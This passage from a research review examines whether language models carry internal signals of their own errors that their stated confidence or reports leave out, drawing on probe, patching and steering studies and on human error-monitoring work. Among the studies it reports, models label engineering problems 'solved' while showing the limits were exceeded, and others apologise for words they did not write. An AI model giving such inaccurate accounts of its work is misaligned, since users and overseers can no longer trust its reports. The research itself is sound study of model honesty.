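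In an earlier version of the experiment, the probe used all the text before the final answer line. But in 56% of the answers to one set of questions, the correct conclusion had already appeared in the reasoning, so the probe might have been checking a finished answer. Kirin therefore used only the first 48 tokens and left out any answer in which a conclusion had already appeared. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token probabilities.

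Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions and added facts about each one, such as its length and the number of steps needed to solve it, to the inputs of the comparison score.

| Information used | AUROC across questions | Right answer scored higher than wrong answer to the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and facts about the question | 0.681 | 52% of pairs |
| Hidden states (the model's activity) | 0.683 | 74% of pairs |
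| Both | 0.734 | 69% of pairs |

Across questions, hidden states improved prediction by only 0.053 over the other information, and the range of uncertainty (−0.006 to 0.109) includes zero. Within questions, they did much better than chance (95% interval 64% to 83%), although there were only 73 pairs. The probe must therefore have picked up something besides question difficulty. Orgad and colleagues also report that probes could distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

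The probe may have picked up something that was also visible in the text. A classifier that used only the words in the prompt and the first 48 tokens chose the right answer in 75% of the same pairs. Timing may explain much of this. In a larger set of 237 pairs, wrong answers usually reached a conclusion sooner than right ones. The probe scored the right answer higher in 76% of the pairs that followed this pattern, but in only 52% of the others, so it may have detected that the model was reaching a conclusion early.

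The result has also not yet held up on another task or in another model. The probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs on primary-school maths problems and in 57% of 102 pairs on the logic task in a related model, and either figure could be due to chance.

Kirin's experiment doesn't involve stated confidence, so it can't show that a probe detects errors behind confident answers. To show that, researchers would need to compare right and wrong answers that the model gave to the same question with the same stated confidence, such as 95%. Sarfati and colleagues collected ten answers to each question, with a stated probability for each, so their data could be used for this test. If the probe still scored the wrong answers as more likely to be wrong, neither the question's difficulty nor the model's stated confidence could explain the difference.

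## Whether a language model uses the error information inside it

Information is *decodable* if a probe can read it from a language model's activity, but the model may not use it. For example, a comma in a question may leave a trace that a probe could detect but that does not affect the answer. To find out whether the model uses an error signal, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

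### Errors inserted into arithmetic

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, report a wide gap between what a probe can read inside models and what the models do. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and wrote out the earlier steps as if the model had already answered them. They made 900 more versions in which one of these steps was wrong. For example, a correct result of 30 might become 31 or 300. Other errors used the wrong operation, unit or percentage. Any later written steps followed from the wrong result.

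They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-4B both with and without written reasoning, which makes five variants. For each variant, they trained a probe to distinguish corrupted chains from clean ones, then checked whether the same probe's scores predicted which inserted errors would lead to a wrong final answer. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | Probe, detecting the inserted error | Best token-probability signal, detecting the inserted error | Probe, predicting a wrong final answer |
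|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

Goel and colleagues call this pattern "knowing but not saying". But the probe may have detected most of the errors from the text alone. When they averaged the activity over the whole prompt, a probe reached an AUROC of about 0.91 at the embedding layer, where the activity reflects only which tokens are in the prompt. For instance, if correct results in these problems tend to be round numbers, 31 would stand out.

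At the last token of the prompt, the embedding layer gave an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and the next layer raised it by about 0.4. The researchers take this as evidence that the signal comes from computation. However, a single layer can carry information from earlier tokens to the last one, so the computation may only gather cues from the text. A probe trained on four types of error detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91, so it can't be relying on a separate cue for each type, but it could be relying on a cue that several types share.

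The near-chance prediction of wrong answers is also hard to interpret. The probe had learned only to separate corrupted chains from clean ones, and it gave nearly all corrupted chains a high score, so its scores varied too little to predict much else. A probe trained directly on the final answers might have done better. The comparison group is another problem, because the paper's formula counts an inserted error as harmful only if the model solves the clean version and fails the corrupted one. Without written reasoning, the models solved only 23–31% of the clean problems, so most of the errors counted as harmless were in problems that the model failed even without them.

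The models also gave little outward sign of the errors. When asked for a confidence rating, they used the two ends of the scale, and answers rated at the top were wrong about as often as those rated at the bottom, though the paper gives no figures. When they answered without written reasoning, none of the 258 answers from each model contained a hedge. But the researchers did not ask the models whether an earlier step was wrong, and a person given a wrong subtotal and asked for the total might also carry on without comment.

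### Using the probe as an alarm

Goel and colleagues then tested whether the probe could improve the answers. When its score passed a threshold, they did one of three things:

- **Reprompt:** add an instruction to recheck the work.
- **Replace the step:** have the model redo the previous step.
- **Branch and pick:** generate four continuations and keep the one with the lowest error score.

The table adds up their results for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 corrupted chains.

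| Intervention | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the step | 21 | 16 |
| Branch and pick | 4 | 1 |

The best result came from Llama-3.1-8B, where branch and pick rescued only 4 answers and broke none. Even a method equally likely to rescue or break an answer would produce four rescues in four changes one time in 16. To credit the probe, the researchers would also need to compare its choices with random choices from the same continuations. According to the abstract, reprompting broke about as many answers as it rescued, but in these results it changed none.

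Replacing the step reduced the share of chains that set off the alarm from 96–100% to 32–39%, but it corrected only slightly more answers than it made wrong. Goel and colleagues take this as a sign that the signal may not cause the wrong answers, and they claim only that it can be decoded. The model may also have made new errors in the redone steps, which a probe trained on inserted errors could miss.

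The main limitation of this study is that the experimenters inserted the errors. A model tends to give low probability to text it would not have written itself, so a probe may detect that a step is surprising rather than wrong. When a model makes its own error, it gave the wrong text a high probability, so this cue is weaker or missing.

### A signal at the end of the answer

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied models' own errors in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The researchers then showed the model each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second answer. The model always wrote the most probable next token, so random variation could not explain a change of answer.

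The researchers recorded the model's activity at the line break straight after the answer, which they call the post-answer newline (PANL). In this kind of model, the activity at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activity at PANL can reflect the question and the answer but not the later request to check the answer.

The model answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. When checking its answers, it accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. So it reported about a third of its errors and made few false reports, like a person with a strict reporting threshold. For the model's own answers, d′, the distance between the average evidence for errors and for correct answers, was 1.67 standard deviations. When the researchers substituted their own wrong answers, d′ ranged from 2.57 for plausible answers to 5.08 for unrelated ones. The inserted errors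 were easier to detect, so results from them may not carry over to a model's own errors.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from research on human confidence. In a first-order system, the signal that selects the answer is also the only source of confidence. In a second-order system, a partly separate signal evaluates the answer and can indicate that it is wrong. They argue that a first-order system cannot detect its own errors because its signal always favours the answer it chose. This argument works for a choice between two options, where the preferred one has a probability of at least 0.5. But the most probable answer to a trivia question may have a probability of only 0.2, which is a reason to doubt it.

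Their data are stronger evidence for a second signal than this argument is. Among wrong answers, token probability did not predict which ones the model would call wrong (AUROC 0.481), while stated confidence did (0.737). A probe at PANL predicted this better than either. The table compares the probe with the best combination of outward measures, such as token probability and stated confidence.

| What is predicted | Outward measures | PANL probe |
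|---|---|---|
| Whether the model calls its answer wrong | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The same, for wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed answer is then right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model's activity contains more information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. The first two rows are weak evidence for this, because the probe learned to predict the model's reports, not whether its answers were right. The high AUROC for wrong answers means the signal was weaker for the errors the model accepted. In this respect, PANL activity is more like the Pe, the late brain signal that is larger after reported errors, than like hidden knowledge of unreported errors.

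The last row is better evidence of information that the model does not report. It covers 856 wrong answers that the model changed, about a third of which became right. The probe modestly predicted which answers became right, and none of the outward measures did. The gap was similar in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B (0.774 against 0.568). The probe still added information when the researchers accounted for a separate estimate of whether the model knew the answer.

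The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had called wrong, and 27% of the wrong answers it had called right. It rarely changed correct answers. The 27% look like errors that the model acted on without reporting. But a single graded signal with a strict threshold for reporting errors could produce the same pattern, since the model may have only narrowly favoured calling these answers right. How strongly it favoured calling a wrong answer right or wrong predicted whether it would change that answer, with an AUROC of 0.907.

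### Restoring and removing the signal

To test whether the model uses the activity at PANL, the researchers took 1,000 questions and replaced each answer's tokens with averages that contained no information about that answer. The model could no longer tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Next, they copied the original activity back at one position and one layer at a time.

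| Position restored | Highest d′ | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 1.23 | About 100% |
| PANL | 0.89 | About 74% |
| Last token of the prompt | 1.25 | About 107% |
| Token after PANL | No recovery | None |

The last row is a clear case of information that a probe can decode but the model does not use. At the token after PANL, a probe could predict whether the model would call its answer wrong, but restoring the activity there did not help the model detect errors.

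Removing the activity at PANL alone had almost no effect, because the last token of the answer carried overlapping information. When the researchers removed the activity at that token in layer 27, d′ was 0.82, and when they removed the activity at both positions, it was 0.31. The model can therefore use the activity at PANL but does not need it when the activity at the last answer token is intact.

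Restoring PANL brings back everything the model stores there, which may include the answer itself. Later layers could then evaluate the answer from scratch instead of using an existing error signal. A stricter test would restore only the direction that the probe reads.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

A model can also act on doubt by declining to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for not answering. This time they told the models that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

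One of the models, GPT-4o, abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its token probabilities from the first round, which the researchers had rescaled to match its accuracy, predicted when it would abstain much better than question difficulty did. Adding stated confidence improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, even though stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right from wrong answers (AUROCs of 0.53–0.60 against 0.63–0.75). A signal can therefore help predict a model's behaviour even if it is poor at identifying the model's errors.

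To get causal evidence, the researchers used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activity while it processes a question. The direction was Gemma 3 27B's average activity on 25 high-confidence questions minus its average on 25 low-confidence ones. Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of questions. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

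The effect is large, but it is less informative because of how the researchers chose the direction. They defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The direction therefore partly represents abstaining, and could change the abstention rate even if the model had no separate signal of confidence. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence, but their measure of these shifts includes the probability of abstaining. Because the model always picks the most probable option, this is nearly the same as measuring whether the model abstains.

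Another experiment avoids this problem by changing the threshold instead of the model's activity. The researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given percentage. GPT-4o abstained more often as this threshold rose, and less often on questions where its first-round confidence had been high. That confidence was measured before the model saw the threshold, so the threshold could not have affected it. The model did not follow the threshold literally. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained about half the time at a threshold of 46%. This experiment resembles the one in which payoffs changed how readily people reported errors, but it does not manipulate the evidence, so the link between confidence and abstention remains a correlation.

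The researchers also looked inside the model for information about errors that its outward confidence did not reveal, and found none. Activity in Gemma 3 27B just before the answer predicted the answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, about the same as token probability (0.62). Any information about correctness that this activity added to token probability and stated confidence did not predict abstention (0.51). The model's abstentions followed its confidence, whether or not that confidence was justified.

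This is consistent with the PANL results from the same model, because the abstention study measured activity before the model had chosen an answer, and that activity could not have contained an evaluation of the finished answer. The set of 1,000 questions is also small for training a probe on thousands of activity values, and a larger set might have given a higher AUROC.

### Which internal states a model can put into words

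Error information might also influence a model in a form that the model can't easily report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to find the activity that a model can put into words, and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from this average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

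Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activity in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ alters $h_{\text{final},t'}$, and the average covers many tokens in 1,000 texts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the step that turns the last layer's activity into word scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. For example, adding activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later.

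At any moment, only about 25 of these directions are strongly active. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activity that a small set of them can describe. They compare it to the information that people can consciously access, but take no position on whether models have subjective experience. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary on the paper, calls it a "reportable subframe".

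To test whether the J-space matters for reports, researchers split the activity for each of many concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside made up only 6–7% of the variation. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and before it named the item, they swapped one part of the item's activity for the same part of another item's. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the part outside, scaled to the same strength, did so in only 5%.

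A probe can read any part of a model's activity, including the large part that hardly affects its reports. This may explain why a model can contain decodable error information without reporting it, but the explanation is untested for errors behind confident answers. Researchers could test it by measuring how much of an error probe's direction lies in the J-space, and by checking whether asking the model about errors brings the error information into the J-space.

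One experiment showed that a model can use information that is absent from the J-space. The model continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters per line. It broke its lines in about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the directions for numbers did not move the line breaks. Numbers appeared there only when the model was asked for the line length. For one passage it answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65. The results were similar across 11 passages.

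Another experiment came closer to testing error detection. The model read a Spanish passage with a French sentence inserted. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or an author who wrote in it, but the model still detected the inserted sentence. Detection therefore did not depend on the language's name in the J-space, although it could have depended on other J-space content, such as a word for a mismatch.

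The lens finds only concepts that a single token can express. It may therefore miss an error signal that the model can report, such as a representation of "the second step is wrong."

### Present, used or reported in each study

The four studies test different links between error information, behaviour and reports.

| Study | Present | Used | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Tested with inserted errors | Not tested directly | Tested with confidence ratings and hedging |
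| Kumaran and colleagues, error detection | Tested with the model's own errors | Tested by restoring and removing activity | Tested with yes-or-no judgements |
| Kumaran and colleagues, abstention | Tested before the answer, with a weak result | Tested for confidence, not for errors | Stated confidence tested as a predictor of abstention |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Tested for languages, counts and other concepts | Tested by swapping activity | Tested by swapping activity |

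Only the error-detection study tests all three links for a model's own errors. In its causal experiments, however, the yes-or-no judgement is both the behaviour and the report, so these experiments can't reveal an error signal that the model uses but doesn't report. The line-length experiment separates use from report, but it tests a character count rather than an error.

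## Applying the human tests to language models

When a probe flags an error in an answer that a language model gives with full confidence, there are two broad explanations. The model may contain error information that its report does not use, or the report may use the same information but with a strict threshold and a scale too coarse to show small doubts. The same two explanations arise in research on people, and four experimental designs from that research could help decide between them for models.

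### One error score and two ratings

In an invented example, a model gives 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, and each answer has an internal error score. Within each group, the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. A probe that reads the score has an AUROC of 0.86. The model writes "90% sure" if the score is above 2.5 and "100% sure" otherwise, and nothing else affects its stated confidence.

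| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 696 | 252 | 73% |
| 90% | 4 | 48 | 8% |

For a rating with only two values, the AUROC is:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_{\text{wrong}} - p_{\text{right}}}{2}$$

Here $p_{\text{wrong}} = 0.159$ and $p_{\text{right}} = 0.006$ are the shares of wrong and right answers that get the lower rating, so the AUROC of stated confidence is only 0.58. The model states 100% confidence in 84% of its wrong answers, and among all answers rated 100, the probe still separates wrong from right with an AUROC of 0.83. The rating depends entirely on the score that the probe reads, even though this result looks like a monitoring process hidden from the report.

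Most of the gap comes from the position of the threshold. Moving it to 0.75, halfway between the two means, would raise the AUROC of the ratings to 0.77. The rest comes from the coarse scale, since four ratings with thresholds at 0, 0.75 and 1.5 would reach 0.84.

When one rating covers most of the range of scores, comparing right and wrong answers with the same stated confidence can't rule out that a single score underlies both the rating and the probe's result. If the scale were fine enough to group answers with scores between 1 and 1.25, the probe's AUROC within that group would be only about 0.53. Researchers can often get such a scale from a language model by reading the probability it gives to each possible rating. For example, two answers that both end in "100% sure" may differ in the probability the model gave to 90.

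Cutoffs also create disagreement in real data. Ghosh and colleagues rescaled confidence to match accuracy, then classed it as high if it was above 0.5. Among 831 answers, 90 combined low stated confidence with high agreement between repeated answers, and only 9 showed the reverse. But in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, stated confidence never rose above 0.5 after rescaling, so it could never count as high in those eight. When they instead subtracted one measure from the other, the average difference was close to zero.

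### What a threshold can explain in real models

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe an extreme case. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. An internal probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

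However, the model's own output already contained most of this information. The gap between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. The gap was smaller for invalid conclusions but still favoured "yes", so the model always answered "yes". Correcting the threshold with a single number, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The probe's remaining advantage was 0.08 in this model and 0.01 in one with 8 billion parameters.

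This suggests that a probe reveals a real dissociation only if it still beats the model's own output after researchers have corrected the threshold and replaced the yes-or-no answer with a graded one. Some gaps meet this standard. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) compared probes with recalibrated answers in models that process images as well as text. On a task involving exact copies of synthetic squiggles, the probes were 15 to 25 percentage points more accurate in all but one model. On two other tasks, their advantage was at most 2.6 points.

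*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) found both kinds of gap on a single speech dataset. In Qwen2-Audio, a poor decision rule reduced performance about three times as much as information missing from the output scores, while in Phi-4-MM the missing information reduced it about five times as much as the decision rule.

A threshold also can't explain answers that rank cases in the wrong order. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two well, but the models' answers often ranked the AI texts as more human than the human-written ones. Moving a threshold changes how many texts a model calls AI-written, but it can't reverse their order.

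These three results show that a model can contain information that it doesn't use in its output. But they concern pictures, speech and texts that the researchers supplied, so they don't show that a model monitors its own answers for errors.

### Bets and graded ratings

In the betting study, high bets identified errors that people were sure they had not made. To run a similar test on a language model, researchers would have it answer each question several times and bet on each answer, and they would record its activity before asking for each bet. They would then compare probe scores for right and wrong answers to the same question that had received nearly the same bet. If the bet and the probe both depend on the same internal score, the probe should do little better than chance at telling these answers apart. If the probe could still tell them apart when the model's probabilities for the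 possible bets were almost identical from one answer to the other, it would be using information that the bet did not use.

In the human experiments, having to judge each response may change the brain signals. Tests on a language model can avoid this problem by requesting the judgment only after the answer, because a later request can't alter the activity recorded at the answer.

Models' bets carry information about their accuracy. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot study, models bet play money on their judgments. Those backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, and those backed by very small bets were much less reliable. The missing step is to compare an internal error signal between right and wrong answers that had equal bets.

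Graded ratings can reveal information that a yes-or-no answer leaves out. In Laubrock's pilot work, four commercial models judged chat messages under five different prompts, and none called more than 16% of the AI-written messages AI under any prompt. Yet the confidence ratings of the largest model, Claude Opus 4.6, separated AI from human messages with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.90. People who read the same messages in another experiment reached 0.82. These results compare how well people and models judge texts. Comparing their metacognition, meaning how well they judge their own performance, would require both groups to answer the same questions and rate their own answers on the same scale.

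The closest test of a model's own errors comes from the error-detection study by Kumaran and colleagues. They trained a probe on the model's activity just after it answered, to predict whether it would later judge that answer right or wrong. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly the model later favoured calling its answer right or wrong, but at only 0.60 with its stated confidence. Much of the information the probe detected therefore seems to reach the judgment, but a yes-or-no answer hides how close that judgment was. A high correlation was likely, though, because the probe was trained to predict the judgment. A probe trained to predict whether the answer was correct would be a fairer test.

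A model's confidence ratings may also reflect whether it will commit to an answer, rather than the answer's perceived accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had models rate their confidence in their answers using ten classes, then choose whether to commit to the answers or abstain. The ratings matched that choice more closely than they matched accuracy. A high bet might likewise show that a model will stand by an answer, even if the model contains signs that the answer is wrong.

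### Moving the reporting threshold

Steinhauser and Yeung used payoffs to change how readily people reported errors, and then checked whether the late brain signal changed. In a similar test on a model, researchers should wait until the model has answered before giving it an instruction about how readily to report errors. They should record activity both at the answer and while the model decides what to report. The later instruction can't affect activity at the answer, so a lack of change there would be uninformative.

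The mean score of the reported errors depends on which errors the model reports. In the worked example, the model reports 48 of its 300 errors at a threshold of 2.5, with a mean score of 3.03. At a threshold of 0.75 it reports 232, with a mean of 1.89. The mean over all 300 errors is 1.5 in both cases. Evidence of a separate signal would be errors with high probe scores that the model still called right, even when its instructions made it so ready to report errors that it rejected many of its right answers.

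Kumaran and colleagues ran part of this design in their abstention study, where they told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. They recorded internal activity in earlier rounds, before the model saw any threshold. They also measured token probabilities under each threshold, and these already reflected the instruction. Internal activity recorded after the threshold is stated might reflect it too, which is a reason to record it at the answer as well.

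The prompt's effect also depended heavily on its wording. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, the model whose activity the researchers could record, so they generated 20 rewordings and used one that made Gemma abstain on every question at the highest threshold.

Other studies have moved the threshold in different ways:

- **Base rates.** Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. An ideal judge would shift its log-odds by 2.77 between the two. Models fresh from pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, shifted by less than this. Most of those with further training shifted by more.
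- **Steering.** Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 models whether using a tool made sense, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Adding a direction to a model's activity changed how readily it said yes, without significantly changing how well it told good uses from bad ones.
- **Temperature.** This setting controls how random a model's choice of words is. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested it as a substitute for payoffs and found that it does more than move the threshold. A different temperature can produce a different answer, whereas payoffs introduced after an answer leave it alone.

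A model may also prefer one answer word regardless of the question. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether to use a tool, then reversed the questions so that "no" meant using it. In four of the models, most of the apparent reluctance to use the tool was a preference for writing "no". A study of error reports should therefore ask both "Is this answer right?" and "Is this answer wrong?"

Payoffs may not work on models as they do on people, either. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports behaviour that makes no sense given the payoffs. Researchers would first have to confirm that a payoff moves the threshold at all.

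### Errors that need no knowledge of the right answer

When a mask hid the target in the flanker task, people could still tell that pressing the flankers' key was wrong. They reported these errors without a measurable ERN. To create such errors in a model, researchers could ask for the birth year of an invented composer and add that the year was odd. The model can't know the year, but if it writes 1846, it has enough information to tell that this is wrong.

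Researchers would compare this mistake with errors on questions that the model can answer when they are phrased differently. Suppose a probe trained on those errors did not respond to the mistake about the composer's birth year, although the model reported it. This would suggest that models, like people, can detect errors by more than one route. But error probes often transfer poorly between tasks, so the researchers would also have to show that the probe works on birth years the model knows, in the same format.

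Testing a model with answers from the wrong category comes close to this design. In their error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues asked who received an engineering award and included "Golden Gate" as an option. A model can reject that option without knowing who won. Unrelated answers like this were by far the easiest for the model to reject. However, the researchers supplied those answers, and they did not compare questions the model could answer with questions it could not.

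Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems in which part of the answer does not exist. One quantity they asked for was the bending moment left in a steel beam after loading. If the load exceeds the beam's collapse limit, no such moment exists and any number is wrong. A model can find this out by comparing the load with that limit.

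Three models (Anthropic's Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash) each rejected at most 2 of 20 impossible beams, although they had calculated the limits precisely in separate questions. Of the 74 replies that accepted an impossible beam or a similar problem with a spinning disk, 27 stated or showed that the limit was exceeded but were still labeled "solved". When the researchers asked only whether new designs were feasible, Opus 5 and Gemini rejected every impossible one.

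The study found a dissociation between two reports and recorded no internal activity. The single label also had to cover four quantities, three of which still had valid answers. Newer models mostly did not show the problem. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs in the main tests, and GPT-6 Astra rejected 69.

### Altered output

In the typing study, researchers could change the word on the screen without changing the keys the typist had pressed. A language model has no such separate record of what it wrote. If researchers replace "Canberra" with "Sydney" before the model continues, it processes "Sydney" as its own text. The only trace of its original choice is in the activity before that word, which had made "Canberra" likely.

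A full version of the typist test would silently correct some of the model's errors as well as insert new ones. If the model claimed the corrected answers as its own while an internal signal still marked the original errors, its report would match the edited text and the signal would match the model's original choice, as with the typists. Inserting errors alone can't show this, because any reader may find an odd word surprising.

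*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 models by inserting errors into their answers. As each model answered simple questions, a program replaced every "the" with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "canoe". In all 19, the eight tokens after the inserted word were on average less predictable to the model than those in its normal answers. The share of replies that remarked on the odd word ranged from 1% to 46%, but fewer than 0.1% stated that a word had been substituted. Some models took the blame, as the typists did. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been trying to be playful, and Qwen2.5-72B apologised for the mistake.

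The drop in predictability is weak evidence of error monitoring, because strange text is harder to continue whoever wrote it, and between 62% and 97% of the replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. Cetoli also didn't ask the models whether anyone had changed their text, so the fact that they almost never reported a change doesn't show that they couldn't.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks the model, after a conversation, whether it wrote all of its earlier replies or someone inserted part of them. An experiment that combined this question with both corrected and inserted errors, and recorded the model's internal activity, would be close to the typing study. Cetoli warns that models tend to answer yes when asked whether they detected something, so the experiment would also need some unaltered conversations.

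### How the human and model signals compare

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers find the signal | They record a response to errors, then try to explain it | They usually train a probe on answers labelled right or wrong |
| When it appears | Before the report | Before the report, in the activity after an answer |
| What moves the reporting threshold | Payoffs, instructions, personal caution | Instructions, stated base rates, steering, training |
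| Record of the original response | The motor command and the feel of the movement | The text and the activity that produced it |
| How researchers test its role | Indirectly, through changes to the task, brain damage or drugs | Directly, by copying, removing or adding activity |
| What a missing report may mean | The person did not notice, forgot, or chose not to report | The output did not use the information, or a threshold or habit of wording hid it |

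### The case for the precedent

The human research is useful first for its methods. Its main difficulty was that a graded signal combined with a strict threshold can look like detection without awareness, and the same is true for a model that answers "yes" 1,200 times. Over decades of conflicting experiments, researchers learned to use graded reports, vary the threshold and separate slips from mistakes. Researchers studying language models can do all three from the start.

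The findings are also similar in that, for both people and models, information about an error can be present before anyone asks for a report, and the report can leave some of it out. People in the payoff experiment failed to report many errors they would probably have reported under other payoffs. A model's yes-or-no answer can likewise omit a difference that is present in its token probabilities.

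Researchers can also run tests on models that they could not run on people. Scalp electrodes record a signal but don't change it, so researchers still can't say whether the ERN contributes to awareness of an error. In a model, they can remove a signal and see whether the report changes, or repeat a question with and without a request for a rating. Klein and colleagues point out that the late brain signal is tied more closely to the moment when people report an error than to the error itself, so differences in timing can look like differences in the signal's size. Timing is easier to handle in a model because researchers know exactly which token they are measuring.

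### The case against it

Researchers found the ERN in brain recordings and then had to work out what it meant, whereas they fit a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. The classifiers that some researchers train on brain recordings are therefore a closer human counterpart to a probe than the ERN is. A fitted probe will use any cue that helps. Villuri and colleagues report that when models write their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text can match or beat a probe on new tasks.

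Training also shapes what a model reports, to a degree that has no clear human equivalent. Laubrock fine-tuned copies of one model on the same 20,000 conversations and added about 2,000 labelled judgments of news texts to one version. The additions improved the model's answers about newspaper and textbook passages but reversed the order of its answers for chat messages. Probes on the texts themselves changed little. A gap between a probe and stated confidence may therefore reflect the training examples more than any lasting division between monitoring and reporting. Training a model to write "100% sure" after every answer would also create a large gap, but that gap would not be evidence of how the model detects errors.

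The comparison is weakest on awareness. People usually notice their slips and can describe noticing them, so researchers have reason to treat a report as evidence of experience and to ask what a missing report means. Nobody has established that language models' reports are linked to experience in this way. If a model does not report an error that a probe can detect, that is not evidence that the model perceived the error unconsciously, or that it perceived the error consciously and concealed it.
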